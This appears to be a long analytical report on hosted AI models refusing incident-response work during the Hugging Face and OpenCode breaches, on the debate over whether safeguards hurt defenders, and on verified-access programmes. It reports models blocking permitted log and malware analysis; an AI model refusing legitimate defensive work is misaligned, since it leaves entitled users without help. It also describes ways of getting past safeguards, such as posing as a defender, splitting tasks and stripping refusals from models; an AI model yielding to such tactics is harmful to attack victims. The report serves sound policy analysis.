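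Accounts differ on which models refused. Fortune, drawing on Hugging Face's later report, says Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company* says the tools came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face wrote of "providers" in the plural, so OpenAI's models may have refused as well, but the evidence that Anthropic's models refused is more specific. "A large part" also implies that the models did some of the work, whereas Hugging Face's July disclosure says only that the attempt failed. The disclosure doesn't say how many requests were blocked, or whether the models declined them or separate classifiers stopped them.

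Anthropic lists this kind of work as benign for Fable 5. The blocks on Fable were therefore either mistakes or part of its deliberate safety margin, and a responder cannot tell which.

### Why live attack logs are different

In the competition study, the models refused none of the requests for log analysis, so a defender who read only that result would not have expected models to refuse requests at Hugging Face.

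One likely reason for the difference is what the logs contain. Many logs, such as lists of failed logins, contain nothing an attacker could use. The Hugging Face log contained commands and exploit code that had just worked against a real company, which gave a classifier far more to flag.

The answer can look dangerous too, because a model has to decode the encoded program in Willison's example to explain it, and its reply may then contain working attack code in readable form. A provider that checks replies as well as requests may allow the request but block the reply. Providers have some reason to be careful, because an attacker whose exploit has failed could paste in the same log and ask what went wrong.

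These blocks are also likely to affect the most important records. If a model read 95% of a log but refused the 5% that contained exploit code, the analyst would learn how the intruder explored the network, but not how they got in or which weakness to fix.

The safeguards had also changed. The students used models from 2024, long before Anthropic widened its safety margin for Fable 5. The older models might have refused Hugging Face less, or the newer ones might have refused the students more. Nobody has sent the same logs to both generations of models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the logs and how much from the safeguards.

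### The switch to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran the model on its own machines. Agents built on it went through the whole log, rebuilt the timeline and separated real damage from decoys.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The attackers had operated from a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, on another firm's servers. Hugging Face reconstructed their actions from the agents' logs in that sandbox, according to a passage of the timeline quoted on the link blog skybrian. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) also quotes from the timeline. The team matched the sandbox logs against Hugging Face's own, and GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the encoded programs.

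Matching the two sets of logs helps check the model's account of events. The sandbox log records what the agents tried to do, and Hugging Face's logs record what happened on its servers. If a command appears in the first and its effect appears in the second, the model is unlikely to have invented that step. The check is weaker for actions that left no trace on Hugging Face's side, and it can't show whether the model correctly explained what a decoded program was for.

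In the July disclosure, Hugging Face reports no error rate for GLM-5.2's analysis and no comparison with a human reading of the same events. Even with the analysis, the team couldn't tell which leftover code was harmless and rebuilt many machines as a precaution. It is therefore unclear whether GLM-5.2 did the work as well as the hosted models would have without their safeguards.

The logs contained credentials for Hugging Face's systems, and running the model in-house kept them within the company. This would have been an advantage even if no provider had refused. A team that investigates with a hosted model has to send such secrets to the provider or remove them first.

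### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face says its agents did in hours what would usually take days. It published no measurements with this claim, but the size of the log makes it plausible. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 6,280 groups of actions would need about 105 hours. Five analysts sharing the work would need about 21 hours each, or more than two and a half working days. A group that contains an encoded program would probably take longer than a minute.

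However, the claim compares analysis by models with analysis by people, so it doesn't show how much time the team lost to the refusals. The team spent time on failed attempts and on setting up GLM-5.2, and may have lost more if the replacement was slower or less accurate. None of the public accounts used here includes a figure for the total.

Hugging Face cut off the attackers on Monday 13 July, and by Thursday 16 July it had reported that its agents had analysed more than 17,000 events. If the log analysis started no earlier than Monday, the failed attempts, the switch and the new analysis together took about three days at most. The refusals may have delayed the analysis by anything from an hour or two to most of that time.

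The effect of a delay also depends on whether the attackers were still inside. On Saturday, they carried out more than five recovered actions a minute, so an hour's delay would have given them time for about 320 more. After Monday, a delay would mainly have held up decisions about which credentials to replace and which machines to rebuild. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that the team worked with GLM-5.2 after containing the intrusion. It is a second-hand source, but its order of events fits the dates. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI made contact. On this evidence, the refusals probably delayed the investigation but not the containment.

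### The break-in at OpenCode

OpenCode Console is a paid online service where teams can store their API keys. An API key lets any program that has it use a provider's models and charge the owner's account. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed a breach from the night before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. Someone had got into an old system that the company was about to shut down, and the keys of 1.4% of Console users may have leaked.

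Some users learned of the breach from their bills. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 on accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic revoked the keys it thought were compromised, Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse, and OpenAI returned the credits the attackers had spent.

Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's founders, says that attackers tried to break into the company's systems continuously for 48 hours, and that the team had to run its own AI agents the whole time to defend them. Frontier models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse once it reached code that might be malicious, according to an Axios report relayed by the Korean broadcaster SBS in *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*.

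This can happen even if the provider doesn't change its rules. An analyst's early questions, such as which accounts logged in overnight or which files changed, contain no attack code. If one of the changed files is malware, the next step is to open it, and a classifier may then block the request. An agent can therefore work normally for hours and stop when it finds the most important evidence. A team that tested its agent only on the early steps would not discover the problem until a real attack.

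Raad complained about the models that analysed malicious code. The press reports don't say that the agents guarding OpenCode's systems also stopped, or that attackers got in because of a refusal.

The team solved the problem by gaining access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates Daybreak Blue to August, so Hugging Face could not have used it in July. Raad said the access helped the team investigate, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

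The wait for access can't have been long. Raad wrote about the refusals on 18 October, and press reports from 20 October already mention Daybreak Blue. That is less than four days after the night of the breach, and the wait itself may have lasted only hours. But OpenCode was unusually well placed to get a quick answer, because it was already working with OpenAI on the stolen keys and its chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users. A small company with no contacts at OpenAI might have waited longer.

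### How the two cases compare

According to a Spanish-language report by Infobae, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, said OpenCode had hit "the same wall" as Hugging Face. The refusals were similar, but the two companies were at different stages of an attack and worked around them differently.

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenCode, October 2026 |
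|---|---|---|
| What the models refused | Analysing logs full of attack commands and exploit code | Analysing code that might be malicious |
| Stage of the incident | Reconstructing the attack, probably after containment | Investigating a breach, apparently while attacks continued |
| What the team used instead | An open-weight model on its own machines | Less restricted hosted models |
| Whose permission it needed | Nobody's | OpenAI's |
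| Longest the delay can have lasted | About three days, including the new analysis | Less than four days, counted from the breach |

Hugging Face could switch models without asking anyone, but it needed the hardware and skill to run a large model at short notice. Running models is part of its business, so few other companies have as much of either. OpenCode needed no extra hardware, but it depended on a provider's decision during an incident. Both companies had to find an alternative after the refusals began. In its disclosure, Hugging Face advises others to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

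The two cases show that current hosted models can refuse to help a legitimate team during a real incident, even with work the provider classes as benign. The competition study could not show this because its requests came from an exercise.

The two incidents are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Companies have no reason to announce that a model analysed malware without refusing, and they may not mention losing an hour to a refusal either. A writer for The Batch, in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, says that his own team had a similar experience, so there are probably other cases. Even a complete list of refusals would not give a rate without the number of incidents in which hosted models helped.

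Both companies also reported on themselves, and each has an interest in how readers see the incident. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when companies decide they need one, although it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenCode had just lost its customers' keys, and readers may blame it less if they think its tools failed. Outside experts have questioned OpenCode's claim that the breach was a "distillation attack", meaning that the thieves wanted the keys to train a cheaper model on the answers of expensive ones. UA.News reports that nobody has proved this claim.

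The refusals are still credible. They fit the published rules and the many complaints from other users, and OpenCode would have had little use for OpenAI's less restricted models if the ordinary ones had worked. It is much harder to establish that the refusals caused harm. OpenCode's keys had probably been stolen before any model refused, since the team was investigating a breach that had already happened, and Hugging Face appears to have shut the attackers out before it needed GLM-5.2.

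## Do the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

The refusals at Hugging Face and OpenCode may have done little damage, but they gave critics of the safeguards a striking example. The critics argue that attackers can pick a model that never refuses, so the safeguards mostly hinder defenders.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who said that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. It also quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. CNA quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, who warned of an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, uses the term "safety penalty"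 for the burden that refusals place on defenders but not on attackers.

Together, their statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Attackers can obtain capable models that do not refuse.
2. Most defenders depend on hosted models that do.
3. The refused tasks matter, and refusals cost time.
4. Refusals therefore stop few attacks.

The inference that the restrictions favour attackers on balance is weak, because attackers who could use an unrestricted model may still prefer a hosted one that is more capable or easier to run. The claim that refusals stop few attacks needs separate evidence.

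### How far open-weight models lag

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations. Refusals hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes declined a task, but asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

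A short lag can still leave a wide gap in ability if the best models are improving quickly. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and AISI notes that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and The Decoder reported the results in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

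| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for developing exploits from 41 known browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws for which a model achieved the most severe kind of exploit | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 helped with all of this without any refusals, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network should be harder to attack.

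The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares the capabilities an attacker can get by downloading a model with those the safeguards are meant to withhold, and the difference is large for writing exploits.

The difference may be shrinking. Anthropic found that the newer GLM-5.3 could develop working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in Transformer. That was a different test, so the figure can't go in the table.

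The gap between open-source and leading US models already looks small for investigation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding weaknesses. Hosted models refused to do this kind of investigation for Hugging Face.

An attacker who does meet a refusal can download a model whose refusals someone has removed by editing its parameters. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) counted over 6,000 such models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The number of uploads doesn't show how many of the models work well, and the editing can damage a model, as it may have done to Llama 3.1 8B in David and Gervais's study.

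The safeguards may explain part of the lag. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of them to learn from. Neither the accusation nor the explanation is proven. If both are right, loosening the safeguards on hosted models would also make the next open-weight models better at attacking.

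### What defenders can run

Cisco Talos says most security teams can't realistically build and run a leading model themselves because they lack the computing power, staff and research budget. This is plausible, but Talos cites no survey, and the SANS figure for AI use in SOCs doesn't separate hosted models from other tools.

Defenders can also use someone else's servers without depending on a model that refuses their requests. Talos itself lists cloud services that run a model of the customer's choice without adding refusals of their own, though it warns that such capacity is often scarce.

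The argument is also in tension with the fact that defenders can download GLM-5.2 as easily as attackers can. A model good enough for attackers should be good enough for many defenders. If GLM-5.2 isn't good enough for attackers, the safeguards on better models are denying them some capability.

The restrictions still affect attackers and defenders differently because of timing. An attacker chooses when to start and can have a model ready, while a defender may discover that its model refuses a request only in the middle of an intrusion, when it is too late to buy hardware or compare models calmly. A SOC can avoid most of this disadvantage by preparing a second model in advance, but a school or a small hospital may have nobody to do it.

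### How often refusals matter and how much they cost

Most refusals probably do little harm. An analyst who can't get a command explained may lose ten minutes looking it up. A few refusals could do a great deal of harm, for instance if an intruder is still inside and the model won't read the code that shows how they got in. Delangue also worries about a provider flagging a company's account during an incident.

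An average refusal rate, such as the 12.2% from the student competition, mixes these cases. Blocks seem to affect live attack material most, so a block is likely to do more harm than a typical refused question. But no public data shows how often a refusal has delayed the response to an ongoing attack.

Later accounts of the Hugging Face case give GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face does. Nvidia, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026), says that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the attack and "contain the intrusion". Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, goes further, saying that the company could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese model. Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 for the log analysis, which came after detection and, on the available evidence,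 after containment. Talos says that the switch delayed the response but does not say by how long.

As a second example, Sacks wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If true, this would be a real harm to defenders, but the source is his own social media post, and fixing software is usually less urgent than stopping an intruder.

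### Attackers who use hosted models

Anthropic's reports describe many attackers who tried to trick or steal their way into restricted models, which suggests that attackers find these models useful.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says the attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, and they split the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, independent researchers doubted that coding agents could automate so much of an attack.

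Posing as a defender is thus a documented tactic, which may be why claims of authorisation didn't reduce refusals in the competition study. A provider that trained its models to accept such claims would help honest analysts, but also attackers who made the same claims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that attackers including suspected state groups, criminals and a lone political activist used Claude for hacking. Some used stolen API keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. The activist did this for a month, and criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but failed to get access.

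These attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model but went to considerable trouble to use a hosted one. They got a lot of help before Anthropic stopped them, so the safeguards on those models were far from reliable. Anthropic ended the operations by investigating them and banning accounts, rather than through refusals. A provider could therefore refuse less, for example by letting its models read attack logs, and still watch for patterns of misuse.

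Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what an attacker can do with them. This may be right, but Fable came out in June 2026, late in the period. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

Threat reports can't show how many attacks refusals prevent. They describe operations that got far enough to be notable, so someone who gives up after two refusals doesn't appear in them. They also can't show what an attacker does after moving elsewhere. Talos claims that state-sponsored groups moved elsewhere after providers banned them, but it gives no source.

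*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes a more limited version of the claim. It argues that restricting the defender's tools adds almost no safety if the threat is a state, an insider or a laboratory testing models with refusals turned off. The laboratory case fits Hugging Face, since public safeguards could not have restrained OpenAI's test models. States are a poorer example, because both of Anthropic's reports include suspected state groups among Claude's users.

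### The dispute over open weights

The argument soon became part of a larger dispute over whether the US government should restrict open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration had already used export controls to block the distribution of two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says the administration made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of release. So even a provider that agreed with its critics might not have been free to loosen its safeguards.

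On 24 July, many technology companies signed an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for defence. The 27 founding members included Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, the group wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were not among the founders, although all but Anthropic signed the letter.

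Platformer regards the Alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Its members have a lot at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts the models. Nvidia concedes that people can misuse open models and strip their safeguards, but says closed systems carry such risks too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a July company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use the results to judge how risky open models are.

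Amodei's main example comes from biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. The example applies less well to security operations, where defenders can often use a model's findings within hours. Anthropic sells closed models, so it isn't neutral, but its September report has a closer example. A suspected Russian espionage group used agents to rework its malware whenever security products began to recognise it, which could leave defenders permanently behind.

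Amodei and the Alliance both oppose a ban on open-weight models, but neither position determines what hosted models should refuse. A government could allow open-weight models while hosted models kept all their safeguards, and a SOC that had an open-weight model ready could still use it when a hosted model refused.

A second dispute, over altered models, followed in November 2026. According to 何's account of Transformer's article, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as uncensored or as having no safeguards. The site's rules forbid models made for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer advertised for offensive operations, but left up other unrestricted models by the same developer.

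The experts in that article disagree about what to do. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security specialist, sees clear risks but accepts that such models help professionals investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because nobody can recall a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants users to be able to adapt a model without removing all its safeguards.

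Attackers and defenders can both use altered models to get around refusals. If one site deleted these models, defenders would lose a convenient source, but attackers could keep the copies they already have.

Some people who accept that refusals cause harm still don't want the safeguards removed. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told reporters that providers should stop applying one set of refusals to everyone and instead control who gets which capabilities. Hugging Face likewise says in its disclosure that the account is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But within a week, the company's chief executive wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions".

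### A narrower conclusion

The evidence supports the critics when it comes to reading attack logs and explaining malware. If a hosted model refuses these tasks, the defender loses time, but the attacker loses little because open-weight models do them about as well. A provider could allow more of this work with little loss of safety. The critics' case is much weaker for writing new exploits, where the best closed models are well ahead and their safeguards may hold attackers back for some months. AISI describes that lag as time for defenders to prepare.

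The broader conclusion, that the restrictions favour attackers on balance, requires comparing two totals. It is true if:

D × r × t × c > A × H

For defenders, D is the number of incidents a year in which they rely on hosted models, r is the share of those incidents in which a refusal blocks work they need, t is the hours lost per blocked incident, and c is the damage per hour of delay. For attackers, A is the number of attacks that refusals prevent, and H is the average damage each would have done.

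Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 such incidents a year, that refusals delay needed work by two hours in 10% of them, and that each hour of delay does $5,000 of damage. The delays would cost defenders $10 million a year. If each prevented attack would have cost $2 million, the restrictions would break even by preventing five a year. If most refusals come after containment, as at Hugging Face, an hour's delay might cost only $500. The yearly cost would then be $1 million, and preventing a single attack would more than justify the restrictions.

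Nobody has published good values for any of these. SOCs could supply the data on defenders by logging each refusal, how long it delayed the work and whether the intruder still had access. Providers could report how many accounts stopped after a refusal, how many rephrased the request and succeeded, and how many they later banned.

It would also be useful to repeat the browser-exploit test on the public versions of the US models, with their safeguards on and testers trying to get round them. A score near Kimi K3's 32% would mean the safeguards keep nearly all of the extra ability from attackers, while a score near 76% would mean they keep back almost none and the critics are largely right about exploits too.

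## Ways to give defenders access

A provider that wants to refuse fewer defenders has to tell them apart from attackers. Asking users who they are doesn't work, because anyone can type "I work in incident response and I have permission to do this". The suspected state group that misused Claude in 2025 told the model it worked for a security firm.

A claim of authorisation can even make a request more likely to come from an attacker. Judging by the published refusal rates, about 6% of requests in the student competition included such a claim. Suppose defenders make the claim at that rate, while attackers send 1% of all security requests and always make it, because it takes no effort. Out of 10,000 requests, about 594 from defenders and 100 from attackers would include the claim. Attackers would then account for 14% of the requests with a claim, compared with 1% of all requests.

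### What a provider can check

Instead of taking the user's word, a provider can check who the user is, what the request contains and what the user does afterwards.

Proving identity takes an honest applicant a few minutes and is considerably harder for an attacker. But it tells the provider nothing about a particular request, and anyone who steals an approved user's key gets that user's access. The provider can examine the content of a request without knowing anything about the user, though defenders and attackers often send the same content. Later requests can distinguish two users who both start by asking what a script does, if one then asks for a detection rule and the other asks to aim the script at a different server. By then the provider has already helped both of them once, and it has to keep records of their work to notice the difference.

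A simple rule shows how the evidence fits together. Let q be the chance that the person asking is an attacker, B the value of the answer to a defender, and H the extra damage an attacker could do with it. On average, answering does more good than harm if:

(1 − q) × B > q × H, which is the same as q < B / (B + H)

The content of a request determines B and H, while the user's identity and behaviour change q. Suppose, with invented figures, that explaining a malicious script is worth $500 to a defender but adds only $2,000 of damage if the user is an attacker, because free tools can already decode many scripts. The provider should then answer as long as q is below 20%. If the user asks for the script to be rewritten so that antivirus software misses it, the benefit might still be $500 but the damage $100,000, and the limit falls to 0.5%. An unverified user with a q of 1% would get the explanation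 but not the rewrite, while a user whose verified identity lowers q to 0.1% would get both.

### Judging a request by its content

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has proposed that providers judge security requests by their technical content rather than by topic or stated intent. Its framework rates a request on five dimensions. The table gives illustrative ratings for two requests about the same encoded script from a hacked payment server.

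| Dimension | "Decode this and list what it steals" | "Rewrite this so our antivirus misses it" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Low, because the script already works | High |
| Offensive risk | Moderate | High |
| Technical complexity | Low to moderate | High |
| Defensive benefit | High | Some, for testing detection |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | High | Low |

A filter based on topic would block both requests as malware work, while one based on stated intent would allow both if the user claimed to be a responder. Under these ratings, a provider would answer the first request and either refuse the second or answer it only for verified testers.

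A request for the complete decoded script in runnable form is harder to classify. The analyst may need only the file names, the network addresses and an explanation, which a provider could supply without the working code. But an analyst checking whether the script has a second, hidden function needs all of it.

Content-based rules require somebody to decide how much defensive benefit outweighs a given risk, and reasonable people will disagree. The system has to interpret an encoded script before rating it, and an attacker can split a job into pieces that are each rated harmless, as the 2025 group did. The rules would therefore mostly help with requests like the log analysis that Hugging Face needed, where the answer is of little use to an attacker. For more dangerous work, the provider needs to know who is asking.

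### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The new version also absorbed Project Glasswing, through which a small group of organisations had used Anthropic's strongest models since April, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The table lists the rules Anthropic had published by early December.

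| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
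| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but slower at present because of demand | None |

Every tier covers Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Most SOCs need only the first tier. Anthropic says that operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government.

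Some activity remains off limits at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic warns approved users that its models and classifiers may still block permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

An organisation applies once, with its legal name, address and registration number, proof of the applicant's identity and a description of its security work. An individual needs a government photo ID. Anthropic may turn down an organisation that it can't verify, whose main business isn't defence, or that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, so it may turn down a capable defender because of the country it is based in, which the defender can't change.

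Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. A SOC's retained data may include customer records or a password that an intruder stole, so the SOC's privacy and legal staff should agree to retention before an incident.

Members of Defense Access also have to protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. Criminals described in Anthropic's September report used one victim's key for about three weeks. A seven-day key would have cut them off within a week, unless they had also stolen its replacement. From 15 December 2026, the tier requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived keys. A SOC whose agent signs in with an API key has to change its login method by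 then, or the agent will lose its extra access.

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten multi-stage attacks, with Opus 5.5 making five attempts at each. Help Net Security reports that without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, none were blocked and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%.

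In these results, Red Team Access removes almost all of the safeguards' effect on the benchmark, while Defense Access leaves most of it in place. The benchmark measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation, whereas a SOC analyst wants to read attack code, so the results don't show how well Defense Access serves defenders. An approved team could still be blocked on one malicious file in five without affecting the results.

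### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced its two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and detection rules. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, along with models OpenAI has trained for security work.

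Organisations can apply for either tier, but individuals can normally apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI also considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. It gives no target time for a decision.

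Blue's main limitation is that it doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

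A Blue team that upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol will get the standard safeguards back, and its agent may begin refusing work it previously did. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers. Anthropic's Defense Access, by comparison, covers its current Opus and Mythos models.

OpenAI has also published a test, using requests to chain exploits together, bypass logins and gain administrator rights. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% through Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which needs Red, completed 95%. Blue therefore barely increases access to help with advanced offensive work, as OpenAI intended. Like Anthropic's test, this one doesn't measure how often Blue users get help with an ordinary investigation. OpenCode's report that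 Blue helped with its breach is some evidence that the tier works, but it is a single case.

Some researchers want Blue to allow more. They complain that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

Daybreak users accept monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and a legal declaration about their work. They may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Approved organisations still have to arrange any exemption from data retention separately.

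### What approval doesn't solve

An organisation that finds out during an attack that a model refuses its defensive requests may have to wait for access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes an emergency route in its guidance on applying. Anthropic aims to process applications within two days, down from the seven business days it was quoting in October, but does not guarantee this. OpenCode's quick admission to Daybreak Blue may not be typical.

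Even a perfect approval process would have to vet defenders before an incident, because an intruder can finish an attack long before a two-day review ends.

Approval also doesn't turn the access on, and a team that hasn't tested the setting may only discover this during an incident. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace other than the default one, and the workspace stays inactive until it meets the security requirements. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default in its coding tool, Codex, so an approved analyst who doesn't turn it on gets the standard safeguards. Programs calling GPT-6.1 Terra have to request the access explicitly, and Terra supports it only for Red customers.

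Customers can use Anthropic's programme through Google's and Microsoft's clouds after linking their accounts. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, Anthropic currently limits the programme to organisations with a data-retention exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags.

Many small organisations buy their monitoring from another firm, whose own approval doesn't automatically cover its customers' systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each managed service and aims to decide in about a week. The firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's systems, but the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

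OpenAI instead sends such firms to a partner programme, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, that lets them use its security models in products, managed services and customer work. A school that could never run its own identity checks and account controls might benefit most from this route. The school should ask its monitoring firm which tier the firm has and whether the approval covers the service the school buys.

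### Models under the team's own control

The other way to avoid a provider's refusals is to control the model. Defenders can do this in several ways, which differ in who is in charge of the safeguards.

| Arrangement | Who sets the safeguards | Where the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the team's own machines | The team, apart from refusals trained into the model | Nowhere else |
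| Open-weight model on rented dedicated machines | The team, within the cloud company's terms | To the cloud company's servers |
| Hosted model with automatic rerouting to the team's model | The provider first, then the team for requests it blocks | To the provider, and then to the fallback |
| Model shared by an industry group | Whoever runs it for the group | To the group's operator |

Memory is the main hardware requirement. In gigabytes, the model itself needs roughly:

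parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

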